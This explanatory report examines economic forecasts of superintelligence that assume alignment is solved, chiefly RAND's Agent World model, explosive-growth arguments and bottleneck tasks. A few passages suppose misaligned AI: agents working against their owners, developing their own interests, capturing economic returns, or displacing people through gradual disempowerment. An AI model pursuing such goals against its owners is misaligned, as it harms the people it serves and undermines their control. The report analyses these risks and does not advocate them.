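# Economic forecasts of superintelligence that assume AI alignment is solved

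## What it means to assume that alignment is solved

Economic forecasts of superintelligence estimate what would happen to output, wages and wealth if artificial intelligence came to do most or all of the work that people do now. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Anton Shenk, 2026) describes published forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over a decade. Many of these studies assume that the AI does what people want, a premise that comes from outside economics. Some economists state this assumption, while others build it into their equations without comment, so that their conclusions about growth or inequality hold only if the hard engineering problem of alignment has been solved.

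Technical alignment is the engineering problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. The alignment assumption is that somebody has solved this problem by the time superintelligence exists. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition, quoted in Naudé's *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes "scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

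Most economic models have no variable for superintelligence or alignment. They use degrees of automation, up to full automation, where machines can do every task in production at least as cheaply as people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025), a survey of the theory, examines when AI will make machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth without them. A large fleet of competent robots might meet that condition, while a brilliant system that could only answer questions might not, because most jobs have a physical part. Superintelligence matters in such models mainly because it would speed up research, including research into better machines.

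### Obedience, benefit and order

People who say that alignment is solved may mean that the AI obeys its operator, that it serves people in general, or that society stays orderly around it. Any one of these can be true without the others, and treating them as one claim causes a good deal of confusion about the forecasts.

*Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one example, a developer wants a hiring program free of racial bias and removes race from the training data. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias. This is a failure of direct alignment because the developer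 did not get what he wanted. In the other example, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged, learns that it is polarising them politically, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what the developer wants, but it is not socially aligned because it harms its users.

Direct alignment calls for better engineering, but social alignment involves conflicts of interest between people, which engineers cannot remove, so Korinek and Balwit assign it largely to laws, markets and social norms. Technical alignment, as most AI researchers use the term, is close to their direct alignment and leaves open whose intentions the AI pursues.

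Obedient AI does not guarantee social order, which depends on courts enforcing property rights, governments being able to collect taxes, and voters keeping some control over those governments. Two obedient armies, for example, can still fight each other. Critics also describe a slower danger called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.

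### The economists' vocabulary

A handful of terms from growth theory recur in nearly every forecast, and a bakery is enough to explain most of them.

A production function is a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. The simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour. Suppose two ovens and four bakers produce 400 loaves a day. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so four ovens and eight bakers would produce 800. Doubling only the bakers would produce fewer than 800, because they would have to queue for the ovens. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, and in a competitive market each unit earns roughly that amount.

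The labour share is the part of income paid as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. If four bakers make 400 loaves and the fourth baker adds 60 of them, each baker earns the value of 60 loaves. Wages then come to 240 loaves, a labour share of 60 percent, and the owner of the ovens keeps the other 40 percent. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), the longer first version of their survey, puts the historical capital share in developed economies at about a third.

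Whether that share rises or falls as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody wants more of one without the other. Factory goods and handmade goods have a high elasticity, since factory goods easily replace handmade ones. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Suppose capital per worker rises by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on each machine has to fall by about 20 percent relative to wages before firms will use all the machines, so the owners as a group receive a smaller share of income despite owning more. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls by only about 5 percent, and their share grows. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity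 is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. Most of the evidence puts the elasticity between labour and capital below 1 today. Much of the work on the economics of advanced AI is about what happens if AI pushes it above 1.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output beyond what the measured quantities of capital and labour explain. Economists usually read it as the level of technology. If two bakeries have the same ovens and the same number of equally skilled bakers, but one makes 400 loaves and the other makes 440 because it has a better method, the second bakery's TFP is 10 percent higher. TFP differs far more between countries. Average income per person in the United States in 2023 was more than 100 times that in South Sudan, and Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, attributes about two-thirds of such gaps to productivity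 rather than to hours worked or available capital.

A bottleneck task, or weak link, stays slow or costly and so limits total output, however productive the other tasks become. For example, if a loaf needs 40 minutes in the oven, kneading the dough instantly does little to speed up breadmaking. Explosive growth is growth many times faster than today's, and a common threshold is 30 percent a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2 percent.

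### Four jobs for one assumption

In a growth model, assuming that alignment is solved means assuming several things at once, some of which are easy to miss because they aren't visible in the equations.

Assuming that alignment is solved means assuming that firms can trust AI with any task. In a typical model of automation, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, without counting the cost of checking the machine's work. Korinek and Balwit explain why that cost could be large. Delegation is useful when the agent is free to use its own knowledge and judgement, but that freedom also lets an agent with the wrong goals do damage. A firm unsure of its AI would therefore keep people on as supervisors. If an AI system drafts a contract in a minute but a lawyer needs an hour to verify it, supervision is a bottleneck, and the firm gets one contract per lawyer-hour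 however fast the AI becomes. Korinek has conjectured that human oversight, with people as the final judges of what AI should value, could be one of the few kinds of work to survive full automation. Modellers who assume that alignment is solved leave out this limit on growth.

The assumption also excludes catastrophe from the growth path. A standard model includes nothing that could permanently halt production. With even a 1 percent chance of irrecoverable disaster each year, the economy would have about an 82 percent chance of getting through twenty years, and the projected output for year twenty would describe only the cases in which it did.

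These models also assume that people receive all the output. AI enters them as capital, which neither owns nor consumes anything, so whatever a robot earns goes to its human owner. *GATE* (2025), a model of investment in AI and its effects on automation, solves for the plan that a benevolent planner would choose to maximise the consumption of one representative agent. By construction, everything the machines make therefore serves that consumer's present or future consumption. The arithmetic of production doesn't require this. Korinek has pointed out in a lecture that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" could function perfectly well without people. Output would still equal consumption plus investment if AI systems did the consuming, or if they reinvested everything for their own purposes.

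Finally, assuming that alignment is solved means assuming that the AI follows its owner's instructions. Legal owners often lack actual control over what they own, as shareholders know from dealing with managers, and economists have a large body of theory about this problem. In that theory, a principal (the shareholder) hires an agent (the manager) who has different goals and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Economists study how to design pay and penalties so that the agent acts in the principal's interest. Growth theorists who treat AI as capital leave this problem out, because capital such as an oven has no goals. The omission matters more when an AI system runs a company or manages a fortune. Korinek and Balwit list three ways things can go wrong even with a single owner: the owner may misjudge what they want, convey it badly, or convey it well to a system that turns it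 into the wrong actions.

Even complete technical alignment would not secure all of these conditions. It would give firms AI they could trust and owners AI that obeyed. But it would prevent only some of the catastrophes, since an obedient system will also carry out an attack if its operator orders one. It would also do little to determine whether people go on owning the machines, which depends on law and on who holds power. A forecaster who assumes alignment is solved, and means by this that AI is obedient, still needs separate arguments about misuse and ownership.

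### Stated, silent and set aside

Some forecasters state the assumption, so readers who doubt it can discount the forecast accordingly. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma (2025) compares an economy of AI tools with one run by AI agents. Sytsma writes that the agents "work reliably for human ends" and lists this among the model's limitations.

Readers have a harder time when a forecast leaves the assumption unstated. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel about who would own the wealth of an automated economy, does not say that its argument requires the AI to be aligned. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed the missing premises: humanity survives and thrives, people remain the main holders of capital, they keep control of their own decisions, and private property stays secure indefinitely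 and at any scale. Two of these four premises concern ownership and law rather than whether AI is obedient. Jan Kulveit, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, mocks the belief that private property "will always be sacred and human".

Debates between forecasters can also leave out alignment. Shenk traces the gap between low and high growth forecasts to three disagreements, none of them about alignment: whether AI's uneven abilities are a passing limitation, how much institutions will slow its adoption, and whether it can automate innovation itself. Two forecasters can therefore differ by close to a quadrillion dollars on output by 2035 while both take for granted that the AI will cooperate.

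A third group acknowledges the question and then writes about something else. In a lecture at a workshop in December 2025, Korinek sorted the economics of advanced AI into "the good" (growth), "the bad" (disruption of the labour market and inequality) and "the ugly" (risk and alignment). He said that unfortunately he did not have very much to say about the last, and he spent most of the lecture on the first two. In the short final part, he argued that people's need for an income and their dislike of great uncertainty, great inequality and very rapid change are themselves human values, so anyone aligning AI with human values has to take them into account. He also described the development of AGI as an externality, meaning a cost that decision-makers impose on others, because a handful of executives decide how much risk to run and will receive much of the gain if things go well, while everyone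 will suffer if things go badly.

In 2020, Trammell and Korinek considered why economists had said so little about catastrophe. At the end of their survey, they called the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI the subject "most conspicuously absent" from it, given how heavily the risk features in futurists' discussions of AI. They attributed the gap to existing models of production, in which they saw no obvious way for more automation or more productive capital to be dangerous. Economists had neglected explosive growth for a different reason, largely convention, because growth theorists preferred models with a constant long-run growth rate.

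Economists assume that the production function, F, rises with each of its inputs, so more or better capital can only add to output. Such an equation cannot represent an AI system that works against its owners. In the few models where AI slowed growth, it did so indirectly, by reducing people's saving or the rewards for innovation. An economist who left misalignment out of a growth model before 2020 may have had no view about the risk, and may simply have used the standard production function.

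The neglect has eased since then. In 2022, Naudé still counted existential risk among the topics that economists neglect, while also regarding it as science fiction for now. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey cites several recent papers on how much consumption a society should give up to make an AI catastrophe less likely. But it discusses the subject only in its conclusion, and the growth models in the body of the survey leave the risk out.

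### Conditional projections and forecasts

A conditional projection describes what follows if certain premises hold and leaves open whether they will, whereas a forecast of what will happen must also account for the chance that they fail. Engineers make a conditional projection when they calculate the load a bridge will carry if its steel meets the specification. Someone else has to check whether the steel does meet it, and the safety of drivers crossing the bridge depends on both answers.

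Much of the literature on superintelligence consists of projections in this sense, and its authors often say so. Trammell and Korinek decline to put probabilities on their scenarios. Trammell and Patel explore what follows if AI eventually brings about growth driven by capital, and they make no claim about when AGI will arrive. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, uses "post-AGI" for "a scenario class rather than a dated prediction". By contrast, the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were asked what they actually expected. Some lowered their growth forecasts because of trade wars, ageing populations, climate change and political instability, none of which appears in a typical model of full automation.

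Let p be the probability that the alignment assumption holds, Y₁ output if it does, and Y₀ output if it does not. Expected output is then pY₁ + (1 − p)Y₀. A conditional projection gives only Y₁. Suppose a model shows the economy growing to ten times its current size, p is 80 percent, and failure means no economy at all. Expected output is eight times today's, but this averages an 80 percent chance of tenfold growth and a 20 percent chance of ruin, so no one in this example would experience eightfold growth. Running the model thousands of times with different values for its other inputs does not account for the risk of failure, because every run assumes that alignment is solved.

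There are still good reasons to study the economics of AI separately from alignment. Economists have no special knowledge of whether a given training method will produce obedient AI, but they do know something about how abundant machines affect wages. Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, tell their audience to "take the march of automation as given" and then study wages, saving and the returns to capital with standard tools. If people keep control of AI, somebody will need those results. Extreme cases are also useful because, as Sytsma argues in defending the RAND scenarios, they help to bound what could happen. People who fear misaligned AI also need an estimate of the benefits, since Korinek is surely right that the central economic problem is to weigh the expected cost of disaster against AI's potential benefits.

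A conditional projection can rank policies wrongly by expected output when the policies also change p. Suppose that, if alignment holds, a fast rollout of AI makes the economy ten times larger and a slow rollout makes it eight times larger. The fast rollout ranks higher in the conditional projection. Now suppose that it also leaves less time for testing, so that alignment holds with a probability of 60 percent under the fast rollout and 90 percent under the slow one, and that failure again leaves nothing. Expected output is then six times today's level under the fast rollout and 7.2 times under the slow one, so the slow rollout ranks higher even though both conditional projections were correct.

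## RAND's projection of an economy run by AI agents

Tobias Sytsma's 2025 study for RAND, an American policy research institute, is the clearest forecast that states the alignment assumption. It also estimates the gains that depend on alignment. Sytsma compares two futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people do their jobs. In Agent World, AI systems do the jobs themselves, at least as well as people, and firms can make more of these systems. The economy grows by 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, averaged over many simulations.

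Sytsma presents both worlds as extremes rather than predictions. Agent World assumes that people have solved safety, alignment and control, and that the economy adjusts without friction or political backlash.

### How the model works

Both worlds share a standard production function. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

where K is ordinary capital, H is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. The exponents fix capital's share of income at 35 percent. In Agent World, agents join the workforce:

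Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here N is the number of agents and ω (omega) is the number of human workers that one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The model adds agents' labor to human labor, so an agent can take over any job with no loss of quality. If agents double the effective workforce while capital and technology stay the same, output rises by 57 percent.

The plus sign in Sytsma's equation reflects the assumption that agents are aligned. An agent that worked against its owner would have a negative ω, and one that needed constant checking would use up some of H. The equation allows for neither, so each extra agent always adds to output.

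Agents run on computing hardware, which has its own equation:

yearly change in C = sY/P − 0.15C

C is the stock of hardware, s is the share of output spent on it, and P is its price relative to 2025. Obsolescence removes 15 percent of the stock each year. The price also falls by 15 percent a year, so by 2045 a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing as it did in 2025.

The number of agents is N = χC, where χ (chi) is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. Nobody knows χ, and Sytsma varies it a thousandfold. At the favourable end, an agent needs about 100 petaFLOP-days of computing (one petaFLOP-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), and at the other end it needs 100,000. The lower figure is close to the computing a human brain does in a working year, by one common estimate of the brain's speed.

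Agents may also help to create more agents, starting in a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030. Sytsma represents this by multiplying χ by (1/P)^η, so that each unit of hardware runs more agents as computing gets cheaper. The exponent η (eta) lies between 0.1 and 1. By 2045, a dollar spent on hardware supports about 36 times as many agents as in 2025 if η is 0.1, and about 660 times as many if η is 1.

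These equations form a loop: higher output pays for more hardware, the hardware runs more agents, and the agents produce more output. Once agents greatly outnumber people, investment can build both inputs to production, and population size stops limiting growth. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising because the model removes this bottleneck there, while population always limits growth in Tool World.

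### The difficulty of new ideas

Technology improves through research, and agents can do research too. Sytsma's equation for new ideas is

yearly change in A = λ × R × A^φ

where R is research effort, λ (lambda) is a constant that sets technology growth at 0.9 percent in 2025, and φ (phi) governs how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers, raised by 10 to 90 percent for the help they get from AI. In Agent World, it is human researchers plus agents, each agent counting for between 1 and 20 people.

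Sytsma sets φ at 0.45 and explains that a positive value makes ideas harder to find, so each further increase in A requires more research as knowledge accumulates. In the printed equation, however, a positive φ makes ideas easier to find, because A raised to a positive power grows as A grows. Jones (2021) uses the same equation in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* and interprets φ this way, with past discoveries helping researchers when it is positive and hindering them when it is negative.

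The text and the equation therefore disagree about the sign, though this may make little practical difference. Growth is the change in A divided by A, so the printed equation makes growth proportional to R × A^(−0.55). Research effort still has to rise about 1.5 times each time technology doubles to keep growth constant. Sytsma may have meant an equation for the growth rate itself with an exponent of −0.45, since only then does a φ of zero give the classic model without diminishing returns, as the text says it should. In that case, effort has to rise about 1.4 times per doubling. If the printed equation is kept and a minus sign is put in front of the 0.45, effort has to rise about 2.7 times.

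All three figures are far below estimates for the US economy. Sytsma cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, for the 0.45, but that number is not among the estimates in the study's working-paper version, which range from −0.9 for one measure of cotton yields to 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.4 for the whole US economy between 1930 and 2015, in an equation for the growth rate. Jones rounds this to about 3, which would make φ about −2. With an exponent of 3.4, research effort has to rise more than tenfold each time technology doubles. Agent World gets part of its lead from a vast increase in researchers, so a realistic exponent would probably shrink that lead. It would not remove it, because agents also produce goods and services directly.

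Sytsma also lets φ shift by up to 0.03 in either direction as agents take over research. A positive shift is supposed to represent agents getting in each other's way, although in the printed equation it helps them. Sytsma finds that even a change of 0.01 moves the growth gap between the worlds by nearly 1 percentage point near the middle of the range and by up to 3 points at its edges.

### How much of the input is guesswork

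Sytsma grades each parameter by the strength of its evidence. Capital's share, population growth and ordinary depreciation are well established. Three others are "highly speculative": the productivity of an agent at work, its productivity in research, and the number of agents per unit of hardware. Another three are "pure speculation": the takeoff year, the strength of self-replication and the shift in φ. These six parameters distinguish Agent World from Tool World. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Sytsma's comparison to illustrate both the stakes and the difficulty of such work, because nobody yet has a model with validated parameters that links technical capability to economic change.

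To find out which guessed inputs matter most, Sytsma fitted a statistical model to the simulation results, then scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The number of agents per unit of hardware mattered most. The share of output spent on hardware and the agents' productivity in research also mattered a great deal, and the other inputs mattered much less.

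Of these, economists can already observe only spending on hardware. Sytsma's range for it runs from 0.3 percent of GDP, based on the world's spending on cloud services in late 2024, to 10 percent, which he likens to a wartime effort. The United States is already above the bottom of the range. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre shells at 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024, though some of that is ordinary office equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the projected American buildout would take about 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. In a typical project, about two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment and the rest on property and power. Values in the lower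 half of Sytsma's range now look realistic for the United States, but 10 percent would still be extraordinary.

The model has no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma argues that the wide parameter ranges partly account for such limits, but concedes that power, cooling and chip manufacturing could cap the number of agents. Many runs end with millions to billions of agents.

### Results, and the runs that drive them

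Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with a different random combination of inputs. Both worlds start from the same economy in 2025.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | 1.8% | 1.8% | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The last figure, an economy more than three and a half times as large, is the least typical of the model's results. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6 percent a year, an economy reaches 2.46 times its original size after twenty years, compared with 1.49 times at 2.0 percent. Agent World therefore ends up about 1.65 times as large as Tool World, which is still a huge gain but less than half the headline figure. Even the mean growth rates give a ratio of only about 2.1. Sytsma incorrectly describes the 3.8-point gap in growth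 as compounding to an economy three or more times as large.

The 3.55 is the average of the final ratios across all the runs, and a few enormous runs dominate it. Sytsma reports that in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. A single run that ends 1,000 times as large adds 1.0 to the average of 1,000 runs. This figure therefore depends heavily on whether growth far above 10 percent a year is possible. Some economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute doubt that a developed economy could sustain even double-digit growth, since none ever has. If they are right, the average should be much closer to 1.65.

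In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World, by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to inefficient agents and too little computing power. Another possible reason is that the Agent World equation leaves out the boost that human researchers get from AI tools in Tool World, even though Sytsma's diagram of the model shows researchers using AI tools in both worlds. A few mediocre agents may not make up for the loss of that boost.

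Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Agent World is about three times as large by 2045 in the summary and conclusion, 3.6 times in the key findings, and nearly four times in the opening description. Sytsma gives the annual depreciation of computing hardware as 10 percent in the text and 15 percent in the parameter table and appendix. The upper limit for an agent's research productivity is 10 in one place and 20 in others. The average and median growth gaps, 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, are consistent throughout, so they are safer to quote.

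The paper's figures differ most on the finding that bears most directly on policy. Sytsma sorted the runs by the share of researchers who are agents. In runs where that share stays below 25 percent, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. In runs where it reaches 90 percent or more, Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 is given as over 15 percentage points in the introduction, at least 25 in the summary and over 30 in the results section. Sytsma concludes that cautious, partial adoption of agents may capture only a fraction of the benefits. The explanation he proposes is the "burden of knowledge", meaning that research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and only a very large workforce of agents can overcome this.

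The simulations don't support this reading. In the model, the share of agents in research results from how cheap, productive and numerous agents are in each run, and where they are plentiful, they also raise output in the rest of the economy. The percentage scale exaggerates the threshold as well. For a fixed number of human researchers, raising the share from 10 to 50 percent means going from one agent for every nine humans to one for each, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent means going to nine for each, which adds nine times as many agents as the first increase. Sytsma did not simulate a government limiting agents to half of all research posts in an otherwise agent-rich economy.

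### What safety would have to be worth

Sytsma then asks how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to justify giving up Agent World's extra output. The method is to imagine a planner who dislikes risk, and to work out for each world the guaranteed amount of output that this planner would accept in exchange for the uncertain range of outcomes. The "required boost" is the percentage by which Tool World's output would have to rise for the planner to value the two worlds equally. (The printed formula is upside down and would give a negative boost, but the table of results is clear enough.)

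The boost is surprisingly small, ranging from 23 percent for a planner who hardly minds risk to 10 percent for one who minds it very much. Twenty years of Tool World's output, discounted at 8 percent a year, are worth about twelve times the GDP of 2025, so these boosts are worth from 2.8 down to 1.2 years of GDP. They are small partly because Agent World's lead takes 10 to 15 years to open up in most runs, and at an 8 percent discount rate a dollar of output in 2045 is worth only 21 cents today. A planner who dislikes risk also gives little weight to the few spectacular runs. Sytsma calculates that if the gap in growth continues beyond 2045, the required value rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

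Sytsma calls even the original amounts a low bar, because preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of control would plausibly be worth far more. The study does not address how likely a catastrophe would have to be, but this can be calculated from the boosts. In the table below, the first three columns are Sytsma's, and the last two were calculated for this report.

| Planner's risk aversion | Required boost | In years of 2025 GDP | Chance of losing everything that cancels Agent World's advantage | Chance of losing 90 percent that cancels it |
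|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.8 | about 10% | about 14% |
| 1 | 21% | 2.5 | any chance at all | about 8% |
| 2 | 18% | 2.2 | any chance at all | 2% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.7 | any chance at all | 0.007% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2 | any chance at all | less than 0.000001% |

With a risk aversion of 0.5, the planner's satisfaction rises with the square root of output. If Agent World has a probability p of producing nothing, average satisfaction falls to (1 − p) times its previous level. The guaranteed output that would give the planner the same satisfaction is therefore (1 − p)² times what it was. Agent World loses its 23 percent advantage when (1 − p)² = 1/1.23, which makes p about 10 percent.

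At a risk aversion of 1 or more, satisfaction falls without limit as output approaches zero, so no finite gain can make up for any chance of getting nothing. This result comes more from the mathematics of the utility function than from anything about AI, so the last column covers a disaster that leaves a tenth of the output. In that case, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 would turn down Agent World if the chance of disaster were above 2 percent.

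These thresholds are rough. They are based on losing output over the whole period from 2025, but a disaster in 2040 would leave fifteen years of output intact, so the planner could tolerate a somewhat higher chance of it. They also leave out any such risk in Tool World, although people could do great harm with powerful tools. If both worlds are dangerous, the relevant number is roughly the additional risk from agents. Finally, the thresholds reflect only output lost up to 2045. Including the value of the lives themselves and of everything later would lower the tolerable risk for anyone who cares about future generations. Sytsma notes a similarity with a 2024 model by Jones, in which even explosive growth may not justify extreme risks.

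Sytsma also estimates that bringing the takeoff forward by one year is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median run, at the same 8 percent discount rate. The estimates range from 20 percent at the 5th percentile to 380 percent at the 95th. One month is worth about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. Since the most cautious planner in the table needs safety benefits worth 1.2 years of GDP, Sytsma infers that safety measures that delay takeoff by about 24 months would offset that entire benefit.

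The calculation overstates the benefit of moving faster. Sytsma measures the gain as the difference between each year's output and the next year's along the same path. This moves the whole economy forward by a year, including the extra population, capital and ordinary progress that year would bring. By the same formula, an economy with no agents that grows at 2 percent a year would gain about 20 percent of a year's GDP, so about a third of the median estimate would remain without any takeoff. The estimate also leaves out any effect of speed on the chance of success, though Sytsma acknowledges that rushing could compromise the safety work on which the good scenarios depend.

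### Alignment as a separate question

In the limitations section, Sytsma accepts that even a small probability of disaster could make it rational to hold AI back despite the lost growth. Sytsma also concedes in a footnote that people might not benefit from everything the agents produce if the agents developed their own interests or if the returns from the agents' work went mainly to the AI systems.

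The same footnote gives three reasons for the approach. An estimate of the gains from aligned agents provides policymakers with a baseline. If agents prove impossible to align, the case for Tool World is stronger. And growth and alignment are separate analytical questions, which economists can assess more cleanly one at a time.

The first two points are sound. The third holds for the growth figures, which are conditional projections. It is much weaker for the required boost and the value of an earlier takeoff, which matter for choices that also depend on the chance of failure. A 10 percent chance of total loss wipes out the advantage of Agent World for the planner who minds risk least, and many people who work on AI would not dismiss a risk of that size.

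Sytsma's second RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), keeps the alignment assumption but words it differently. In the 2025 model, the agents do not pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. In the 2026 model, they pursue "the operators' intended objectives" and remain under human oversight, which is technical alignment in the strict sense. The two versions are easy to confuse when there is a single economy and a single planner, as in Agent World. The 2026 model has two rival blocs, and in some of its simulations a modest early lead in AI grows into lasting economic dominance. In those cases, the people of the other bloc fall further behind because the leader's agents are perfectly aligned with their own operators.

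## How fast output grows when AI can be trusted with every task

RAND's average of 5.8 percent growth a year for an economy run by AI agents is well within the range of published views. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will raise American output by less than 2 percent over ten years with the argument that it could push world growth above 30 percent a year. Economists can get either result from standard models of production, depending largely on whether people keep doing some kinds of work, for example because nobody trusts AI to do them.

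### Output that buys more workers

The argument for explosive growth depends on the same loop as RAND's model, in which output funds AI workers who produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments for and against this loop in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a paper for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

The loop can produce explosive growth even if technology never improves. Erdil and Besiroglu start from

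Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where A is a fixed level of technology, K is ordinary capital and L counts human and AI workers together. The economy invests a share s of its output, partly in AI workers and partly in ordinary capital. They calculate that output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost is about $15,000, based on hardware prices of the time and a common estimate of the brain's computing speed. The condition then holds if the economy invests at least 20 percent of its output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. But the $15,000 covers only computing and electricity, and an AI plumber would also need a body. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest all its output to reach 30 percent.

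Research strengthens this feedback loop. Suppose that output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, which rises with research, and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. Two identical economies produce twice as much as one, so β should be about 1 once AI has replaced people. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. An economy that doubles its machines, AI workers and research therefore ends up with about 2.5 times its old output. Because output has more than doubled while capital has only doubled, the next round of investment is larger relative to existing capital.

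Today people are a separate input that does not double along with capital and research. If β is only 0.35, the value RAND's model uses for the exponent on capital, doubling capital and research raises output by about 59 percent, and the feedback loop fades. Full automation puts β well above 0.68, the tipping point in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which is why they find that growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can do most or all tasks.

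Above the tipping point, growth keeps speeding up. With β at 1, each doubling of output takes about 20 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes eight, and the formula reaches infinite output after about fifty years. Limits on land, energy or something else would stop a real economy from following this path long before then.

Erdil and Besiroglu measure the usual 30 percent threshold for explosive growth against the previous record for world output rather than the previous year's output, so a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against confidence in that estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

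### The tasks that stay with people

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that bottleneck tasks, or weak links, will limit total output. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), gives an example from economists' own work. Today's desktop computers are nearly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists' productivity has not risen in proportion. They invert matrices much faster, but they still have to decide what data to use and which hypothesis to test.

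Jones illustrates the argument with two groups of tasks, easy and hard to automate, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. With that elasticity, output is a harmonic mean:

1/Y = s/E + (1 − s)/H

Total output is 1/(s/E + (1 − s)/H), where E is output in the easy tasks, H is output in the hard ones, and s is the share of tasks that are easy. E, H and total output all start at 1. If machines make output in the easy tasks unlimited, s/E falls to zero and total output rises to H/(1 − s). If people keep 10 percent of tasks and put the same effort into them as before, H stays at 1 and total output can rise at most tenfold, or fourfold if they keep 25 percent.

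These ceilings hold only if the people who used to do the easy tasks do no other work. If they all move into the remaining 10 percent of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers. H rises to 10, and the ceiling becomes 10/0.1, or 100. With 25 percent of tasks left, the ceiling becomes 16.

| Share of tasks left to people | Highest output, same effort on those tasks | Highest output if all freed workers move into them | Average growth per year if the economy reaches the higher ceiling in 20 years |
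|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 7% |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 15% |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 26% |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 58% |

The higher limit assumes that a former truck driver is as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, so the realistic limit is somewhere between the two.

The last column shows a weakness in the bottleneck argument. A bottleneck limits how rich the economy can get, but not necessarily how fast it gets there. An economy in which humans still do a tenth of the tasks could grow at close to explosive rates for twenty years. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Anyone who expects growth to stay in single digits throughout therefore needs another reason, such as slow adoption or a large share of tasks that are hard to automate.

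Bottlenecks start to slow the economy well before it reaches the ceiling. Suppose again that people still do 10 percent of tasks, which take as much effort as before. When machines do the other 90 percent ten times as productively, output is 5.3 times its starting level. Another tenfold increase in the machines' productivity raises output only to 9.2 times its starting level. By then, the automated tasks have become so cheap that buyers spend 8 percent of their money on them, down from 90 percent, so further improvements in the machines affect only a small part of the economy.

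The ceiling on output is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 10 percent of tasks left to people at the same effort, an elasticity of 0.25 lowers the ceiling from 10 times to about 2 times, while an elasticity of 0.8 raises it to 10,000 times. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many people who invoke bottlenecks never say how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow, and the complaint is fair because that amount varies so widely with the elasticity.

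### AI that people do not trust

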